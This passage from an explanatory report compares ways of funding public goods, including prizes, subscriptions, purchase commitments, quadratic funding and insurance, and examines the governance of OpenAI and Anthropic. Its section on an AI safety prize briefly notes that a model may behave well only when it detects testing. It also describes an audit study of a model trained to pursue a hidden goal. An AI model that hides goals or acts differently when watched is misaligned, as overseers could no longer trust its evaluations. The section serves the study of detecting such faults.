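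The Lean Focused Research Organization, for example, started in 2023 to improve Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check. Lean is free to use, so a start-up would have had trouble earning a return on it.

The first of these organisations were founded only in 2021, so there is little evidence yet on how they compare with ordinary grants. Choosing the wrong tool is expensive when a whole team depends on it. A useful tool also needs maintenance after the team's five years end, and OpenSSL's history suggests that users won't necessarily pay for it.

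### A prize for repairing software

DARPA, the Pentagon agency that built ARPANET, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real programs, so it knew the right answers. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and one that DARPA hadn't planted.

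Total prize money was $29.5 million, according to DARPA (2024), but only $8.5 million depended on the final. DARPA gave $7 million to seven small companies at the start so they could afford to compete, and $14 million to the top seven teams in the semifinal. These early payments reduced the financing problem that VaxGen had faced, but the teams still bore much of the risk, since those that missed the final got nothing for their second year.

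Finalists also had to release their systems as open-source software. Without that condition, the winner might have charged more for its system than volunteer projects could afford. The prize replaced the revenue the winner gave up.

Running the systems is cheap. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put the final's computing cost at $359,000, or about $152 for each successful task. That excludes development costs such as the engineers' time and the prizes, so it shows only what a user would pay to run a finished system.

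DARPA then offered another $1.4 million for using the systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Persuading power companies and hospitals to adopt the systems has been slower. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. A prize for inventing a tool gives potential users little reason to install it, so a funder who wants the tool used may also have to pay for its adoption.

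### Antibiotics by subscription

England is trying to pay for the insurance value of antibiotics that doctors keep in reserve. The health service pays a fixed annual fee for access to a drug, however little doctors use it. A panel scores each drug, and the score determines the fee, as NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* explains:

| Share of the maximum score | Annual fee from England |
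|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million |
| 70% to 79% | £15 million |
| 60% to 69% | £10 million |
| 50% to 59% | £5 million |

The company bears the risk of developing the drug, because it can't apply until the drug is approved or approval is expected soon. After that, the health service bears the risk of paying for a drug it rarely needs. The company must guarantee supply and can't reward its sales staff for selling more.

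A contract paying £10 million (about $13 million) a year would bring in roughly 17 times what Achaogen's antibiotic earned in 2018, but Achaogen's operating losses that year were more than 14 times the fee. England would therefore need other countries to pay too. Investors interviewed for OHE's *Proposals for a Novel UK Antimicrobial Subscription Model* thought the top two fees were enough for England's share of a worldwide incentive, but the bottom two were not.

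They also found the terms unpredictable. Contracts last three years at first and can run for up to 15, but the health service can lower the fee or end a contract if it decides the drug has become less valuable. That protects taxpayers from paying for an obsolete drug, but it makes the contract less useful to an investor deciding whether to fund ten years of research. In a related study, OHE scored hypothetical drugs resembling those in development, and the best reached 79.2%, just short of the score needed for the top fee. Strong trial evidence in resistant infections was especially hard to provide, as Achaogen found.

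The health service began paying for two antibiotics in 2022 that were already on sale. The government has since committed £1.6 billion over 16 years, according to PIRU's *Evaluability assessment of the antimicrobial resistance (AMR) subscription model*. New contracts were due to begin in April 2026, but *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026) reports a delay.

Nobody yet knows whether the subscription brings new drugs. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called it world-leading in *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), but PIRU, a health policy research unit, notes that no independent evaluation has tested whether it achieves its aims. Drugs take many years to develop, and investors also respond to other countries' policies. PIRU suggests looking first at what investors do and whether other countries copy the idea. There is some sign of copying, since the European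 Union adopted a voluntary subscription model in November 2026, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026).

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In the mid-2000s, the bacterium pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine existed, but poor countries couldn't afford it, and versions better suited to them were still in trials. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment, a promise to help buy a product at a set price once it meets a stated standard.

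A manufacturer had to promise to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion proportional to the supply it promised. This share was paid as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses. Gavi, the international vaccine fund that ran the scheme, bought the vaccine with contributions from the countries that used it. The World Bank held the donors' payments on its own balance sheet, which made the donors' promise more believable than an ordinary government announcement.

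The scheme addressed two problems. The families who needed the vaccine had little money, and a manufacturer that built a factory first would have had little power to negotiate the price afterwards. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain why the subsidy was tied to how much vaccine a manufacturer promised to supply. If donors had simply added $3.50 to each dose until the money ran out, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected all the money, only more slowly.

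One of GSK's contracts shows how the promised subsidy could change a company's decision. GSK agreed to supply 18 million doses a year for ten years from 2014, and received 9% of the fund, or $135 million, according to Gavi. Ordinary sales at $3.50 a dose would bring in $630 million over the decade, so the subsidy raised the average price to $4.25.

GSK's costs are private, so the rest of this example uses invented costs. A firm with the same contract spends $2 to make each dose and needs a $200 million factory. It wants a 10% annual return and starts selling doses the year after it pays for the factory. The table shows what the ten years of profit are worth to the firm when it makes its decision.

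| Terms | Value of future profit | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment, and buyers push the price down to $2.50 | $55 million | No |
| A price of $3.50 without the subsidy | $166 million | No |
| A price of $3.50 with the subsidy | $282 million | Yes |
| The same, but countries order only half the doses | $188 million | No |

The commitment makes the factory worth building, with $82 million to spare. The firm still bears the risk that countries order too little, but the subsidy reduces the loss because it applies to the first doses.

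The same commitment would do less for a vaccine at an early stage. Suppose the firm first had to spend $50 million on research. With a 90% chance of success, its expected gain before subtracting that cost would be about $74 million, so it would invest. With a 30% chance, the expected gain would be only $25 million, so it would not. The donors would then have to add about $85 million to the subsidy's value to get the firm to invest.

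### Did the commitment work?

More than 150 million children received the pneumococcal vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to Kremer and colleagues. They helped design the scheme, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They find their best comparison in the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had risen at the slower rate. This evidence is suggestive, since the two vaccines may have differed in other ways.

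*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), argues that the scheme did not speed up research, because the manufacturers had begun developing their vaccines before it existed. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money, and the first rival from a developing country, the Serum Institute of India, qualified about a decade after the launch. Supply also fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

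MSF is right about research, and Kremer and colleagues largely agree, since they describe the vaccine as close to market when the scheme began. They defend the scheme mainly as a way to get factories built, and note that shortages of rotavirus vaccine were worse than shortages of this one.

The dispute over price is harder to settle. MSF thinks better-informed negotiators could have paid less than $3.50. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, but they calculate that offering $3.50 was still better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse the lower price, because losing the vaccine would have done far more harm than overpaying. This is a good argument for risking overpayment, but it could justify almost any price unless the buyer also demands information about costs, as MSF recommends.

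Kremer and colleagues also warn that companies with nearly finished products have the strongest reason to lobby for a commitment. Politicians may prefer these products too, because they bring results before the next election. A funder who wants to support earlier-stage research may therefore have to resist pressure from both groups.

### Letting small donors direct the money

The methods above all need an official or a committee to choose the target. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, lets donors choose. People give to the projects they value, and a sponsor such as a government or foundation tops up each project according to a formula:

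total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's donation. If three people give $1, $4 and $9 to a neighbourhood air-quality monitor, the square roots are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so the project receives 6 squared, or $36. The donors give $14 and the sponsor adds the other $22. If one person had given the whole $14, the sponsor would have added nothing, because nobody else would have shown that they wanted the monitor.

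The formula is meant to correct free-riding. At these amounts, each extra cent from the first donor would add about six cents to the project's total, so she keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth a sixth of a dollar to her. The second donor stops at two sixths and the third at three sixths. Those fractions add up to one, so the project grows until its last dollar is worth a dollar to the three of them together, which is the best size for the project.

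This works only if donors decide separately. Someone with $14 could open 14 accounts and give $1 from each. The square roots would add up to 14, so the project would receive $196, and the sponsor would pay $182 of it. Real donors can cheat in a similar way by agreeing to support each other's projects. Gitcoin, a platform that has used the method to fund open-source software, has had to screen out fake accounts.

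Donors and the sponsor usually pay before the work is done, so they bear the loss if it fails. The method suits tools with many users who know what they need, such as small software libraries, but is less suitable for vaccines against a disease that few donors have heard of. If the sponsor has to shrink the top-ups to fit its budget, the funding projects receive is also no longer the best amount.

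### Rules that make companies pay

Liability requires a company to pay for harm it causes, so the company bears the risk of its own carelessness. Liability needs no budget and no official to choose projects. But it works poorly when victims can't trace the harm to the company, or when the damage exceeds what the company owns.

Compulsory insurance can raise that limit. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $5 million a year would halve that chance. Under liability alone, the precaution would save the company an expected $500,000 a year, so the company wouldn't take it. If the law required $20 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be about $20 million a year. The precaution would then cut the premium by $10 million a year, provided the insurer could see that it worked.

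In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, Cristian Trout proposes compulsory insurance for the developers of the most advanced AI. It would cover only catastrophes, because customers and ordinary insurers already give companies reasons to prevent smaller accidents. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, since it would in effect be insuring itself. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer.

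Such an insurer could also pay for shared safety research. If a project cost $50 million and reduced expected claims against each of five developers by $20 million, no developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $100 million in claims. The developers would in effect be buying a public good together, and none could refuse to contribute. Trout accepts that insurers wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to their customers' current products, so grants would still be necessary.

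The nuclear industry offers a partial precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and their jointly owned insurer takes the organisation's ratings into account. But nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of many failures from the behaviour of pumps and valves, and AI insurers would have much less evidence to work from. Critics of insurance as regulation also cite insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or settled for superficial checks. A single insurer would face less pressure to cut prices, but it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes. No policy can compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the industry's growth, though his case for leaving small accidents alone doesn't obviously serve that interest.

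A tax on computing power would raise money before an accident happens. Gartner forecasts $4 trillion of AI spending in 2027. If half of that went on taxable computing, a 0.5% tax would raise $10 billion, ten times what the largest AI safety donor expected to give in 2026. AI companies would pay the tax when they bought or used computing power, and rivals in the same country would pay the same rate.

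The tax would match danger only roughly, since a hospital's AI might use as much computing as a risky experiment. Companies might also move abroad. And raising the money doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend it well. From 1983, American nuclear utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards permanent storage for their waste. The government stopped collecting the fee in 2014 with tens of billions of dollars unspent, and the country still has no permanent site for that waste.

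### What would a prize for AI safety need?

DARPA could check its contestants' work because it had planted the flaws itself. A prize for AI safety would need a similarly clear test. Good behaviour alone would not be enough, since a model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

Researchers can plant faults in AI models too. In 2025 a team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four groups of researchers to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. A funder could build many such models and pay for methods that reliably distinguish them from sound ones.

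The test would have to be large enough to rule out luck. A detector that guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten models right, so if 40 teams entered such detectors, about two would pass. With 100 models and a pass mark of 80, almost none would.

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, and a larger test would not solve that problem. DARPA's finalists had to adapt their systems after the contest because real software flaws differed from the planted ones. They could confirm a real software flaw by making the program fail, but nobody has an equally reliable way to confirm that an AI model has a hidden goal.

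Contestants would also tailor their methods to the test. A funder could keep the test models secret, replace them each round, and hold back half the prize for a year while paying outsiders to try to break the winning method. Cryptographers did something similar when they attacked each other's proposals for NIST's new codes. The delay would make the result more trustworthy, but teams would wait longer for their money, so small teams would need advances, as they did in DARPA's contest.

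A purchase commitment might work for safety tools that AI companies could install, such as monitors for AI agents. Donors would add to whatever a company paid for an approved tool. Kremer and colleagues recommend such part-payments for products at an early stage, because a buyer who has to contribute won't buy a product that meets the specification but isn't useful. But an AI company may want a tool that only makes its models look safe, so an independent body would have to approve the tools. That body would have to update its standard as models changed, without making tool developers fear that it would change the standard just before they met it.

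For now, pull funding seems best suited to narrow parts of AI safety, such as finding planted faults or securing the computers that store models. Grants are better for working out what would make a model safe, because no one can write a test for safety until that research is done.

### Does public money displace private money?

Public funding achieves less if companies or donors would have paid anyway. In 2000 Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed studies of research spending, about a third of which found that public money displaced private spending. Later work is mostly more encouraging. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence budgets to separate cause from effect, and estimated that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to about a 5% rise in privately funded research.

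Two studies of American small-business grants suggest that public money helps most when it pays for an early test that investors consider too risky. Sabrina Howell compared companies that narrowly won or narrowly missed grants from the US Energy Department. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from about 10% to 19%, apparently because it paid for a prototype. Later grants of about $1 million had little effect. Scott Wallsten's earlier study of the wider American programme found that the grants displaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar.

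James Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated that each dollar of government grants to a charity reduces private donations by about 75 cents, mostly because the charity does less fundraising. A funder can reduce this effect by requiring recipients to keep raising money elsewhere.

Extra money can also push up salaries. Austan Goolsbee found that much of the increase in American government research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers. If a new fund raised AI safety budgets by 20% and salaries rose by 10%, the field could afford only about 9% more work. Grants that train new researchers would ease the shortage of researchers, though slowly.

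Displacement should be smallest where few others are paying, as with biodefence stockpiles, and largest where companies already have commercial reasons to act, as with making AI agents reliable. The table matches each funding method to the problem it suits best:

| Problem | Method | Who pays, and when | Who bears the loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can specify or sell the result | Grant | Governments or donors, in advance | Funder |
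| A shared tool is too large for a university laboratory | Focused research organisation | Usually donors, in stages over a fixed term | Funder |
| The test is clear but the best approach is not | Prize | Sponsor, when a team passes | Teams, less any advances |
| A product must be ready but rarely used | Subscription | Health service, every year after approval | Developer before approval, health service after |
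| A nearly finished product has poor customers, or buyers who may force down its price | Purchase commitment | Donors and buyers, on delivery | Manufacturer |
| Many people each benefit a little and know what they need | Quadratic funding | Small donors and a sponsor, usually in advance | Donors and sponsor |
| Harm is traceable and the company can afford to pay for it | Liability | Company, after the harm | Company |
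| Harm is traceable but too large for one company | Compulsory insurance | Companies, through regular premiums | Insurer up to the policy's limit, then the company and its victims |
| Protection needs a steady source of money | Computing tax | AI companies, as they buy or use computing | Depends on how the government spends it |

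## Do organisations founded for a public mission keep to it?

Grants, prizes and subscriptions need a funder who keeps paying. To avoid depending on one, some founders have created organisations that earn money from customers and have founding documents that commit them to a public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest examples, and both have changed their structure as they grew.

### What the law requires

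Founders can choose among several legal forms, which differ in what directors must do and who can hold them to it. These are the American rules, mostly those of Delaware, where both companies registered:

| Form | What the people in charge must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Use its assets for its stated purpose, and pay no profits to insiders | State attorneys general, the tax authority, and the charity's own directors |
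| Company controlled by a charity | The charity's directors must serve its purpose, and the company's directors must follow the company's charter | The charity, by replacing the company's directors, and attorneys general, through their power over the charity |
| Public benefit corporation | Balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose | Shareholders who own 2% of the company, or $2 million of shares if it is listed and that is less |
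| Company with a special trust | Trustees must follow the trust's purpose when they choose directors | Whoever the trust agreement names |

Suppose the board of a public benefit corporation could release a risky AI model now and earn $1 billion, or delay it for three months of testing. If the directors have no conflict of interest and consider the decision carefully, a court will probably accept either choice. This legal form therefore protects directors who want to put the public first, but does little to make them do so. Members of the public can't sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit.

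### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI started as a charity in 2015. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donations came to only about $130 million, far too little for the computing power that large models need. In 2019 it created a company under the charity's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the investors' caps would go to the charity.

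On 17 November 2023 the charity's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but nearly all the employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the charity in control of a company with almost no staff.

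OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. By the time OpenAI accused the group of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it had already agreed to leave the charity in control.

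In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation under its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a product's release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But the two boards overlapped heavily, and the foundation had a year to find at least two directors who did not sit on both. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the company. The charity's board did try in 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, which lends some support to Weissman's view.

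The restructuring also removed the caps on profit. In return, the foundation got about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. To see what this exchange meant, suppose the caps of all the investors added up to $1 trillion, which is an invented figure:

| Value of the company | Charity's share under the caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
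| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these numbers, the foundation gains from the exchange unless the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. It will also receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the last row. But OpenAI introduced the caps in case AI made a few investors extremely rich, and the foundation gave up the most in that case.

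### What the foundation has paid out

According to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*, the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce the technology's risks, but hasn't said how quickly it will spend the money. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including early spending on the $25 billion commitment. At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

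Actual grants have been much smaller. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation's first fund gave $40.5 million to 208 American community groups in December 2025 and then another $9.5 million, with $50 million more to come in 2026. The $50 million already given and the $125 million for scientific data that the foundation announced in September total about $175 million, though it may have made other grants.

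US private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion for a foundation with $130 billion. The rule doesn't apply to public charities, the category OpenAI's non-profit has used, and selling so many shares quickly would be hard. Still, $1 billion a year is less than 1% of the foundation's assets.

### Anthropic's trust and its share listing

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, set it up as a public benefit corporation in 2021. They later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. It chose Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, as one of them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says that trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their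 own successors.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It can't itself stop a model's release, but it can choose directors who would. Even that depends on the trust filling its board seats, and in early October 2026 one of its four had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trust agreement was still secret, so outsiders couldn't check how shareholders might amend or dissolve it.

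Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the securities filing for the sale, kept the trust's power and gave the seven co-founders a new share with 50.1% of the general vote:

| Decision | Who controlled it before the listing | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | The trust | The trust |
| Two directors | Common shareholders | The co-founders |
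| One director | Investors with voting preferred shares | The co-founders |
| Most other shareholder votes | Common and preferred shareholders | The co-founders |

People who buy Anthropic's ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the company's filing. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares don't carry general votes. The listing therefore moved power from investors to the founders. The founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

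Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is sceptical of the trust. He writes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The current trustees' backgrounds give his view some support. The trustees are the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They might well spot a reckless deal, but would need technical advice to judge whether a model was safe.

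Before the listing, Anthropic also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half. But *Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026) compared the company's announcement with its filing and found that Anthropic owns the fund, and that its board decides what to give away until it approves other arrangements. Nobody outside Anthropic can make the fund pay out in the way that an attorney general can take a charity to court for misusing its money.

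### Lenders, hospitals and Elicit

Two AI companies are too few to show what usually happens to organisations with a public mission, but microfinance offers a larger sample. Charities began lending small sums to poor people in the 1970s, and many later became companies to raise more money. Critics feared "mission drift", in which lenders abandon the poor for customers who want bigger and more profitable loans.

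The Mexican lender Compartamos is a mixed case. It began as a charity, became a company in 2000, and sold 30% of its shares in 2007 for about $450 million, while charging borrowers more than 85% interest a year. But it also reached about ten times as many borrowers in 2006 as in 2000. Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman later ran a randomised trial of its loans and found modest benefits and little sign of harm.

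Across the industry, the evidence for drift is weaker than the famous case suggests. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm studied 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years and found that the average loan had not grown. But lenders with higher profits or higher costs tended to make larger loans. A later study by Bert D'Espallier and colleagues found that after lenders converted from charities to companies, their loans grew, though their interest rates fell. Loan size is an imperfect measure of drift, because a lender that keeps its poor customers for years will lend them more as their businesses grow.

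The evidence from American hospitals is similar. Karen Joynt and colleagues compared 237 hospitals that had become for-profit with similar hospitals that had not. The converted hospitals' finances improved, but their death rates and share of poor patients changed no differently from those of the other hospitals. Evidence from nursing homes is a reason not to generalise from this. Atul Gupta and colleagues estimated that when private equity firms bought nursing homes, deaths among short-stay patients rose by about 11%. Most of these homes were already run for profit, so they had not abandoned a public mission when they were sold, but the result shows how much harm stronger profit motives can do when patients can't easily judge quality.

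Elicit, a small AI company, grew up inside Ought, a non-profit that studied how AI could help people reason. In 2023 it became a separate public benefit corporation with $9 million from investors, and it raised another $22 million in 2025. Its customers are researchers who want accurate summaries of studies, largely the same people Ought wanted to help. Similarly, a microfinance lender's borrowers are both its customers and the people it was founded to help. But most of the people AI safety is meant to protect will never buy anything from the company concerned, so the reassuring results from microfinance apply better to Elicit than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

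### Does revenue capture the mission or pay for it?

On one reading, an organisation that depends on customers gradually redefines its mission as whatever they will buy. OpenAI's history offers several examples. It began by encouraging its researchers to publish, but in 2023 it withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. It gave its safety team far less computing power than it had promised, and it dropped its profit caps. Planet, a satellite company with an environmental purpose, now grows mainly by serving armed forces and governments.

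This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Anthropic's founders can outvote every shareholder, but the company still has to pay its suppliers. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from September 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The roughly $117 billion the company kept from its share sale will help, but over time it will have to sell a great deal of AI to pay for what it has ordered.

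The other reading is that revenue pays for things that grants never could. OpenAI's charity raised about $130 million in donations and ended up with a stake worth a thousand times as much. If the foundation gave away only 1% of that stake each year, its annual giving would be ten times the total donations the charity had received. Safety researchers also need access to the strongest models, which no donor could have afforded to build. And Anthropic's delayed training run suggests that a company under commercial pressure can still make some sacrifice for safety.

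The evidence so far supports the second reading for money and the first for control. OpenAI's foundation could become one of the largest charities in the world, but the charity lost when it tried to overrule the business. A large charitable fortune is poor compensation if earning it made AI more dangerous, and no one has a good way to weigh the money against the added danger.

### Who pays the critics?

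Money for AI safety comes from very few donors. Coefficient Giving, which gave an estimated $400 million in 2025, gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded largely by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, distributed about $34 million that year. An organisation that Coefficient Giving turns down has few other places to ask for several million dollars.

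Most of this money came from older technology fortunes, but the donors have ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round. Moskovitz also invested but later moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

AI wealth could soon exceed the older fortunes. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. At the offer price, the seven pledges come to about $112 billion. Including its fund and the employee donations it matches, Anthropic expects roughly 20% of its shares to go to the public good, which would be about $280 billion. If donors spent 5% of that each year and gave a tenth of the spending to AI safety, the field would receive $1.4 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving expects to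 give in 2026.

This creates a conflict of interest even for a donor who wants nothing for herself. Suppose she holds $10 billion of AI shares for charity, and a proposed safety law would cut their value by 5%. The law would cost her causes $500 million. Researchers who hope for her money may also hesitate to criticise the company it came from. Such conflicts don't always decide what people do. Tallinn, for example, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, despite his stake in Anthropic. Donors can reduce the problem by selling their shares early and letting independent grantmakers choose who gets the money.

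### Signs to look for

Rising revenue and rising grants fit both readings. The useful evidence comes from decisions in which the mission costs the company money.

The clearest sign that an organisation is keeping to its mission would be a foundation or trust that blocks a profitable release and survives the reaction. If this never happens, the directors may be weak, or managers may be avoiding plans they expect the directors to reject. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing the objections they raise and what the company changed as a result. Anthropic could also publish the trust agreement and fill the trust's board seats quickly.

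Spending is easier to check. If revenue pays for the mission, the share of computing power that goes to safety research should not fall as sales grow, and some of that research should be work that doesn't improve the product. Grants should rise towards the 5% a year that the law requires of private foundations. Some should go to the company's critics and to projects that don't use its models, such as stockpiles of masks. If most of the help comes as credits for the company's own products, or the grants shrink whenever the company needs money for another data centre, that would favour the first reading.
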